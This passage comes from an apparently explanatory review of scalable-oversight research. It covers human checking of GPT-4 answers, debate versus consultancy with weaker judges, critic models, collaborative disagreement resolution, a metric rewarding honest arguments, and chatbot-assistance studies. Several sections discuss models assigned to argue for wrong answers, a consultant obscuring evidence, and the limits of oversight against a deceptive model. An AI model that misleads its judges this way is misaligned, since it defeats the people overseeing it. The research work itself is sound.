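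Participants sometimes caught the model's errors. Each had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered theirs correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or combined pieces of information that led them to the right answer. Only one participant reported knowing the answer beforehand. People who had read arguments for both options did better on these questions, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

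Cross-examination can therefore work, but participants lost more by rejecting the model's right answers than they gained by catching its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

### The main study

The main experiment gave people more time and let them look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, each of whom worked through 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants followed the same steps:

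1. They estimated the probability that each of the two options was right.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing only that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75%.
3. They revised their estimates.
4. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave their final estimates.

To test whether guidance would make people better supervisors, the researchers also gave half of the participants six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, these included the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

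The guidance did not improve scores. Participants who had it got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about 8 points, and scores varied so little between people that even a 2-point improvement now looks unlikely. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the 39 who took part later, under revised instructions and with a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer. The second group was small, so it is unclear whether these changes were the reason.

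Participants still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so a ceiling effect cannot explain this null result. Poor guidance was part of the reason. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many suggestions would also have taken a long time to follow up. Even the good ones may not have helped people much if they lacked the background in law or surgery to interpret what they found, which would be a floor effect.

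Participants also tended to believe the answer they were supposed to be checking. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One person who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

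Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answers. This group averaged 73%, so GPT-4's answers seem to have added almost nothing to what people could find themselves. But individual scores varied much more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them.

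One possible reason is that GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's score towards its own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. If so, an average uplift near zero would hide large effects in opposite directions. But the group had only ten members, who weren't randomly assigned to it, so its results can't establish this.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of assistance and questions with two options. They did not test more elaborate methods, such as debates in which two models answer each other's arguments over several rounds, and they say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any new method with simply deferring to the model, and testing whether it still works as questions get harder and models improve.

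## Judges deciding debates between AI models

The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments had to find the flaws in a model's answer themselves, whereas in a debate a second model looks for them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that two equally capable AI systems arguing against each other would show a less capable judge which answer was right.

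Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with two simpler procedures, using questions with two possible answers:

- In direct answering, the judge reads the question and picks an answer without help.
- In consultancy, the researchers assign one answer to a stronger model, which argues for it. The judge asks it questions over three rounds and then decides. Each question comes up twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one.
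- In debate, two copies of the stronger model defend opposite answers. They argue for three rounds, and the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary use of an AI system, because in both, one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. The paper adds that human judges in an earlier consultancy experiment made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

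Debate beat consultancy on every type of task that Kenton and colleagues tried, but they warned that consultancy is easy to beat because, half the time, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Direct answering is the more informative comparison, since it shows how well the judge could do without any debate.

### Hiding a text from the judge

The 2024 study used nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and four models of different ability each served as judge. These models are long out of date, but the study's design shows why it matters what the judge lacks. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. In five others, on subjects like mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

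| Judge, weakest first | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Hiding the article from the judge ensures that the judge always has something to learn from debaters who have read it, because even a very capable judge cannot know what a particular story contains. If the debaters are only more capable than the judge, it may have little to learn from them. A weaker model may already know the answer to a science question, and the debate then gives it little except a persuasive case for the wrong answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no ability that it lacked.

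Gemma 7B's results look like a floor effect. Kenton and colleagues thought it was probably too weak to learn anything valuable from the debates.

The hidden-article results are weaker evidence for oversight than they seem. Every judge did best when given the article, so the judges mainly lacked information, and the debates supplied some of it. Someone who supervises a more capable AI may have all the relevant information and still be unable to evaluate it. Unlike a verified quotation, which helps anyone who can read, a mathematical argument helps only a judge who can follow it.

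Kenton and colleagues also varied the strength of the debaters, which comes close to varying the quality of the help. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but the judge's accuracy differed little between debaters when nothing was hidden. They suggested that judges depend more on debaters for information they cannot get themselves. This is what one would expect if a judge's own ability conceals the quality of a debate.

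In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) paired many judges with many debaters. On questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models made better judges but were no better at misleading a judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role. The researchers found the results promising because they suggest a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. The results also mean that a high score in a debate experiment may reflect the judge more than the debaters.

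### When a critic helps

By 2026, results on debate were mixed, especially for judges with full information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published that May, examined when debate works. In its version, a proposer model writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, decides for itself whether the solution is right and gives its reasons. A weaker judge reads the problem, solution and arguments, then labels the solution right or wrong.

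For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This is a fairer comparison than the consultancy in the 2024 study because no model has to defend an answer chosen for it.

The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

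| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
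| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The critic's advantage over the judge explains the pattern better than the judge's ability to solve the problems does. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was with only the solution in front of it. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the last pairing. The judge's solving ability does not fit the pattern, because among the programming pairings, the judge that solved the most problems gained 14 points and the judge that solved the fewest gained nothing.

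*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own study, describes a case where the critic succeeded. The problem was to construct a tree, a branching structure of linked points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program wrongly accepted a total of 3 as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, and approved the program. The critic gave the minimum total and an input that would break the program. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced a small failing input and rejected the program.

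Most of the benefit in the successful pairings came from catching wrong solutions like this one. Judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. If developers use the verdicts to train a model, approving a wrong solution rewards flawed work.

The critic's first message was enough, since removing all the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in these pairings. The extra text alone does not explain the critic's benefit, because adding a second consultant instead of a critic to the Qwen pairings produced no clear gain with the larger judge and made the smaller judge worse.

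### The same debates with a stronger judge

The researchers then gave the unchanged programming transcripts from the largest Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had played the proposer and critic. The score without a critic rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, while the score with a critic stayed at about 83% to 84%. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

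This demonstrates concealment very directly, because the help was identical word for word. Testing these debates with only the stronger judge would have shown less than a quarter of the benefit.

Without a critic, though, the stronger judge was still almost 20 points short of a perfect score, and adding the critic made up only a small part of that gap. The judge and critic were the same model, so they probably failed on many of the same programs.

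The judge's instructions also accounted for some of the original 14-point gain from debate. The first version told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test of every solution. This made the smaller Qwen judge reject too many correct solutions when it had no critic. With simpler instructions, its score without a critic rose to 77.4%, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats the lower figure as the more reliable estimate. Clumsy instructions can thus exaggerate the value of help by lowering the baseline score.

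### A critic with nothing to add and a judge who does not check

Debate can fail because the judge is already as good as the critic, or because the judge uses the critic's arguments poorly. To check for the second cause, the researchers read samples of the judges' verdicts. The next table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
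|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

In one debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the proposer's program worked for every input except zero, and the critic pointed this out. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the critic's correct objection with high confidence.

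A judge that is already as good as its critic needs either a better critic or no critic. If the judge instead ignores sound objections, it needs different instructions or training, and a better critic may make no difference.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Their experiment cannot show that both conditions are necessary, because the two unsuccessful pairings met neither. A judge that blindly copied a much better critic would also improve. In the three successful pairings, the judges finished within 3 points of the critic's score, roughly what copying would have produced. Only the transcripts suggest that these judges checked the critic's claims.

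Giving gpt-oss-20B a much stronger critic would help separate the explanations. If its score still didn't rise, the judge would be the problem. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that their two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

### Recording beliefs before the debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked judges to choose between two statements both before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A final verdict alone wouldn't have shown whether the debate changed anything. The study covered ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes.

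The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general subject. This left plenty of room for correction and let the researchers see how often debate led people to abandon a right answer. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

| Judge and procedure | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
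|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| People, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 198 | 84.9% | 90.4% | not available | not available |

The counts of changed answers and the number of judgments for GPT-5.2 are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report. The improvements for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but Claude's decline narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

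Final scores alone would be misleading here. Claude finished more than 20 points above the people, although its debates had probably done more harm than good. Of the people's 23 changes, 19 were towards the right answer. If they had changed their minds without regard to which statement was true, a split that favourable would occur less than 2% of the time. Their final score of 57.6% is weaker evidence that the debates helped, since guessing would give 50% and a group of 92 could reach 57.6% by luck.

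In consultancy, accuracy hardly moved, yet more than 40% of the participants changed their answer, abandoning right answers about as readily as wrong ones. The overall change in accuracy hides these switches, so it matters to count changes in both directions. Participants' average confidence also rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate, so people's sense of having learned something is a poor measure of the help.

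The title of the study contrasts people with AI models, but much of the contrast between these people and Claude may come from their starting points. Both gave up about 10.5% of their initially right answers. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers and Claude corrected 18%, but Claude also had far fewer wrong answers to correct. Combining each judge's rates with the other's starting accuracy gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

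| Rates of change | Starting at 41.3% | Starting at 85.3% |
|---|---|---|
| People's | 57.6% (+16.3) | 81.5% (−3.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 47.5% (+6.2) | 79.0% (−6.3) |

At these rates, debate helps either judge at the lower starting accuracy and harms either at the higher one. The effect changes from help to harm at a starting accuracy of about 77% for people and 63% for Claude. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think the models had little room to improve because they had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

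The calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same, but they might not, because the few questions Claude missed were probably harder than the many that people missed. When the researchers instructed Claude to start from true or false beliefs, its average accuracy began at 52.3%, and debate still didn't improve it. However, Claude may have kept to a false belief in that test simply because it was following instructions.

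GPT-5.2 improved despite its high starting accuracy. It started almost level with Claude, and its net gain of 11 correct answers was more than a third of the 30 it had missed. Most of the other models tested without assigned beliefs showed no clear change. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so even a judge with plenty of room to improve can become less accurate if it handles a debate badly.

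### Letting the models agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes replacing the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two models that disagree try to find the specific point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

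The researchers tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which two models initially disagreed and one of them was right. Judges averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with the collaborative procedure. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have given 50%, so on average the debates didn't help these judges decide which model to believe.

Whether collaboration or debate worked better depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges by their unaided scores. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. They did not repeat this comparison with their other pair of advisers because the judges' unaided scores were too similar. The reversal therefore comes from one pair of advisers, and the differences are fairly small.

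Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a dispute, while weaker ones find an agreed answer easier to verify. However, the judge GPT-4o-mini may have done little verifying. The two advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and it accepted at least 99.5% of the agreed answers, right or wrong, so its score depended almost entirely on theirs. Such a judge adds almost nothing to the advice it gets, as with SmolLM3-3B, which adopted every suggestion.

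Approving nearly every answer the advisers agree on could be acceptable if they are honest and usually right. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally give reliable reasoning, and say that dishonest models would threaten both procedures. But the supervisor would also approve nearly every mistake the advisers agree on. Copying the more accurate adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than collaboration, although a real supervisor might not know which adviser was more accurate.

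### Measuring the reward for honesty

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a procedure in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually answer simple questions correctly, so the judge would score well. But it would provide no oversight, because it would believe a dishonest model just as readily.

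Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run a procedure twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. They record how strongly the judge believes the model each time:

agent score difference = log(belief in the right answer when the model argues for it) − log(belief in the wrong answer when the model argues for that)

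If the judge gives an honest model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest model's answer 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, the difference is zero, and the model has no incentive to be honest.

The experiments use a version based on squared errors to avoid infinite values. It simplifies to twice the difference between the two beliefs, so beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.4, and the maximum is 2.

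An invented example shows what the measure adds. A model argues for the right answer on 95% of questions. The judge trusts almost everything it says under one procedure and checks its claims under the other.

| | Trusting procedure | Checking procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the right answer when the model argues for it | 95% | 94% |
| Belief in the wrong answer when the model argues for it | 90% | 30% |
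| Average belief in the right answer | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| Agent score difference, logarithmic | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Agent score difference, squared-error version | 0.10 | 1.28 |

The judge's average belief in the right answer rises by only 2 points, because the model seldom argues for a wrong answer. The agent score difference rises sharply because it gives honest and dishonest arguments equal weight. A supervisor worried about future dishonesty would learn much more from the agent score difference.

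Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters and consultants, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. The judge alone scored 1.24 on the squared-error version, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 81%. Debate raised the score to between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. Consultancy lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.37, because the judge believed dishonest consultants almost as much as honest ones. The judge was fairly capable, but its ability did not conceal the bad help.

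The judge's own knowledge still affects the new measure. A judge who is certain of the answer believes honest arguments completely and dishonest ones not at all, which gives the maximum score of 2 under any procedure. Suppose the judge in the invented example already knows some of the answers and responds to the other questions as before.

| Share of answers the judge already knows | Trusting procedure | Checking procedure | Difference |
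|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.64 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 1.93 | 0.12 |

Both scores rise as the judge knows more, but the difference between the procedures shrinks in proportion to the share of questions the judge does not already know. When the judge already knows 90% of the answers, even the trusting procedure looks excellent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that in a debate where both sides write their arguments at the same time, the measure is another form of judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever side the model takes. Comparing the procedures only on questions the judge does not already know would restore the full difference of 1.18, but researchers would first have to record what the judge believes without help.

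## The same tasks with a better and a worse assistant

One way to test whether recipients hide the quality of their help is to give similar people the same tasks with better and worse assistants, then measure how much of the difference between the assistants remains in the people's results. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides such data for a strong and a weak chatbot, whereas most debate experiments compare procedures for informing a judge.

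The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions on physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics from MMLU, the exam collection that Bowman and colleagues had also used. Participants recruited online answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. They were randomly given either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Some had to answer each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, while others could go straight to it. Nobody could paste the question into the chat, so people had to put it in their own words.

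In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann reanalysed the answers of 667 people. They report that, working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. When people worked with the chatbots, the 32-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama fell to about six points.

The simple model from the crossword example predicts a smaller fall. If people kept every answer they knew and accepted correct advice on all the others, 44.5% of the gap, or about 14 points, would remain. On these figures, people's results hid the quality of their help even more than ideal listeners' results would.

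### Why so little of the gap remained

Much of the discrepancy comes from how the models were tested. The 71% and 39% match the models' scores when they had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to work anything out. With a participant, the chatbots could reply at any length. When Chang and colleagues tested the models without restricting their replies, GPT-4o scored about 87% and Llama about 64%, weighted by the number of questions in each subject.

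That gap is 23 points, and the simple model predicts that about 10 of them would remain. People who went straight to the chatbot got about 78% right with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, a gap of 9 points. Among those who answered alone first, the gap was about 6. (Chang and colleagues weighted the five subjects equally and reported gaps of 25, 9 and 5 points.) The longer replies also reverse one of the reanalysis's comparisons. People with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o did when it answered with a single letter, but lower than it did when it could write out its answers.

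The next table applies the simple model to each subject, using the models' unrestricted replies and the people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | People alone | Gap between chatbots alone | Predicted gap with people | Actual gap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80% | 11 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Moral scenarios | 76% | 23 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Physics | 51% | 35 points | 17 points | 17 points |
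| High-school maths | 43% | 21 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| College maths | 34% | 32 points | 21 points | 6 points |

About 70% of the gap disappeared on the moral questions, where people did well alone, and about half disappeared on the physics questions, where they got half right. College maths is the exception, but with only 38 college questions, chance could explain the difference between 21 and 6.

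People were not ideal listeners, despite the good match elsewhere. Among those who answered first, the chatbot helped correct 54% of wrong answers and led people to abandon 10% of right ones. For cases where only the person or only the chatbot was right, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of right answers that people kept to the share of right advice that they adopted, and got 1.47. In the simple model, that sum is 1 − h + f, so f exceeded h by 0.47. This meets the condition for concealment but is far below the ideal listener's difference of 1. The estimate is rough because it uses the single-letter tests to decide whether the chatbot was right.

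The way people asked also affected the help they got. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations, and only 34% followed the pattern of an ordinary test, in which someone asks the exact question, gets an answer and submits it. They also examined questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that people got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Often the person had asked a related question or left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

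Conversations could also improve the advice. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people correctly answered questions that the chatbot almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of them, the chatbot had given the right answer. This probably narrowed the gap between the chatbots, since Llama alone got fewer questions right than GPT-4o, which left more room for improvement and less for decline. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the chatbot alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

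The fall from 23 points to 9 or 6 is therefore partly due to people already knowing some of the answers, and partly due to the chatbots giving different advice in conversation than in a test. Scoring what the chatbot told each person would separate these effects.

### Separating two kinds of ability

Group averages can't show whether skilled people concealed the difference between the chatbots more than unskilled people did. Each person's raw score is also a poor measure of skill, because it is based on three questions and some people got harder ones than others. Riedl and Weidmann addressed this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that place people and questions on the same scale.

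In the simplest version, each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. If Ana and Ben each get two out of three questions right, but most other people failed Ana's questions and passed Ben's, the method gives Ana the higher ability estimate.

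Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by searching for values that fit all the answers. Three answers give little information about one person's ability, and someone who gets all three right could in principle have unlimited ability. Riedl and Weidmann's method avoids such extremes by pulling each estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there are fewer answers.

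They gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with a chatbot. Each question also has a difficulty for people working alone and an adjustment for people with a chatbot:

- Alone, the chance of success depends on solo ability − solo difficulty.
- With a chatbot, it depends on collaborative ability − (solo difficulty + adjustment).

The experiment was designed so that solo and collaborative ability could be estimated separately. Every person worked both alone and with a chatbot, and on average about five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with a chatbot. If someone does better with a chatbot than other people do on the same questions, the method raises the estimate of that person's collaborative ability but not of their solo ability. Collaborative ability includes everything that helps a person succeed with a chatbot, such as asking clear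 questions, noticing errors and knowing when to accept an answer.

Treating solo ability and ability with a chatbot as separate predicted people's answers clearly better than treating them as one. The correlation between the two was 0.34 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.54), so people who did well alone tended to do well with a chatbot, but there were many exceptions. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Their solo ability was measured better, so the 0.34 figure may exaggerate how distinct the abilities are. Even at 0.64, differences in solo ability account for only about 41% of the variation in ability with a chatbot.

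People with low solo ability gained the most from the chatbots, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with a chatbot than without. Riedl and Weidmann warn that this is partly a ceiling effect. Item response theory reduces the problem by treating a rise from 50% to 80% correct as the same gain in ability (1.4 units) as a rise from 90% to 97%. But when people get nearly everything right, it is still hard to tell how much more they could have gained.

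### Whether skilled people hid the difference

People were randomly assigned a chatbot, so the better and the worse assistant each had users of every ability. Riedl and Weidmann used their fitted model to estimate how often each chatbot would turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. The uplift in the next table is the helpful changes minus the harmful ones. The figures for accuracy alone are also calculated from their estimates.

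| Solo ability | Accuracy alone | Uplift with GPT-4o | Uplift with Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 41% | 34.5 points | 26.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Middle third | 51% | 25.5 points | 17.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Highest third | 67% | 14.1 points | 7.0 points | 7.1 points |

Uplift falls steeply as people become more able, but the difference between the two chatbots hardly changes. If everyone had been an ideal listener, that difference would have fallen from about 14 points in the lowest third of ability to 8 in the highest. Instead, someone comparing the chatbots would have learned almost as much from the most able people as from the least able.

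Compared with GPT-4o, Llama, the worse chatbot, led people to abandon about 6 more of every 100 right answers and helped them correct about 9 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. Because these two figures are close, the difference in results between the chatbots depends little on how many right answers a person starts with.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because its model assumes that the difference between the chatbots is the same on the ability scale for everyone. Under that assumption, able people's scores can hide the difference only by approaching the maximum. Riedl and Weidmann tested the assumption separately and found no sign that either chatbot worked relatively better for more able people. But they measured each person's ability roughly, with three solo questions, which would tend to make such a pattern harder to detect.

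There was clearer evidence that the help hid people's own ability. In another version of the analysis, a one-unit difference in solo ability shrank to 0.46 units once people had a chatbot. An employer or a teacher who saw only the assisted answers would have had trouble telling who was good at the subject.

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the chatbots. One of their reasons is that people improved even on questions the chatbot could not solve alone. But they counted a question as unsolvable if the chatbot got it right no more than half the time when replying with a single letter. Llama got 43% of the elementary maths questions right that way and 88% when it could write out an answer, so it could probably have solved many of the "unsolvable" questions.

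A different analysis, based on unrestricted replies, better supports the idea that some of the benefit comes from the conversation. In cases where both the person and the chatbot would probably have been wrong alone, together they did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two.

### Advice without a conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to data that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The data come from the three tasks mentioned earlier, in which people saw an AI's answer but could not ask it anything, and did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

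| Task | People alone | Gain where the AI was right | Loss where the AI was wrong | Total effect of right rather than wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews | 87.7% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points | 17.2 points |
| Judging beer reviews | 81.5% | 11.3 points | 13.2 points | 24.5 points |
| Law-school admission questions | 58.2% | 24.7 points | 14.2 points | 38.9 points |

In the simple model, the gain is (1 − s)f and the loss is sh. Their sum more than doubles as unaided accuracy falls from 87.7% to 58.2%, as expected if skill makes the quality of advice harder to see. Most of the increase comes from the gains, because people who did worse alone had more wrong answers to correct. But the tasks also differ in other ways. The reviews had two possible answers and the law-school questions had four, and the AI made mistakes on only 23 of the 120 questions.

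People also differed widely in how readily they followed the AI. On two of the three tasks, they differed in this almost as much as in judgement. A person who defers a lot looks skilled when the AI is usually right, but would look much less skilled with a worse one. Ranking people by their assisted scores therefore mixes skill with willingness to defer.

### A careful forecaster and an overconfident one

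GPT-4o and Llama differ in size, training and style as well as accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) instead made two assistants from one model, GPT-4 Turbo, by changing only the instructions. One was told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an unusually accurate record of predictions. It was to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things had happened before, then weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. The other was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates.

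In November 2023, the researchers asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December, and analysed the answers of 991 of them. Participants had to send their assistant at least one message, but beyond that could use it as much as they liked. A control group had an older, weaker model that was instructed not to make forecasts.

Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants were also asked for their own forecasts. The next table gives the assistants' errors as percentages of the true figure, and people's errors in units of the control group's spread on each question. The rows are ordered from the largest difference between the two assistants' errors to the smallest.

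| Question | Careful assistant's own error | Overconfident assistant's own error | People with careful assistant | People with overconfident assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% | 471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| AI papers posted online | 55% | 322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Dollar against the rouble | 15% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Commercial flights | 4% | 46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
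| Computing rate of the Bitcoin network | 49% | 57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| US transport share index | 6% | 13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Average | | | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The careful assistant's own forecast was closer than the overconfident assistant's on every question. But users' errors were smaller than the control group's by 24% with the careful assistant and 28% with the overconfident one. That difference was small enough to be chance.

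The Bitcoin question produced such large errors that it influenced the averages far more than any other question. Without it, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and removing a different question could have favoured the overconfident assistant.

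Six questions are too few to show which result is typical, but the pattern suggests that advice quality mattered when it differed enough. People did better with the careful assistant on the three questions where the assistants' own errors differed most, and better with the overconfident one on the other three. If each assistant's three wins had been spread at random among the questions, the careful assistant's would have fallen on those first three only one time in 20.

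When the answer is a number, people can also get a better result from worse advice, because an error in the advice can cancel their own error in the opposite direction. The careful assistant's forecasts were too low on five of the six questions, while the overconfident assistant's were too high on all six. Suppose the true figure is 100 and a woman guesses 50. One assistant suggests 51 and the other 157. If she moves halfway towards the advice, she ends up at 50.5 with the first and 103.5 with the second, although the second assistant is further from the truth. This may have happened on the Bitcoin question, where one assistant was 49% too low and the other 57% too high. We can't check this without the forecasts people made before they saw the advice.

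Recipient skill probably does not explain the similar averages. The control group's errors leave plenty of room for improvement, and few people have a good idea of next month's flight numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues expected less skilled forecasters to gain more, as less skilled workers had in several workplace trials, but the data did not consistently support this.

The researchers measured skill crudely, though, using three short probability questions and how well participants guessed other people's average answers. They then split participants into a higher and a lower half. They acknowledge that such a brief test allows only rough comparisons and could not identify consistently excellent forecasters. The study could easily have missed a real difference in uplift between good and poor forecasters.

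Both groups beat the control group, so people didn't all ignore their assistants. But use was optional, and people may have used the assistants for facts and ignored their predictions. That could have made the two assistants look alike, because both had the same underlying knowledge. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions could learn that from either.

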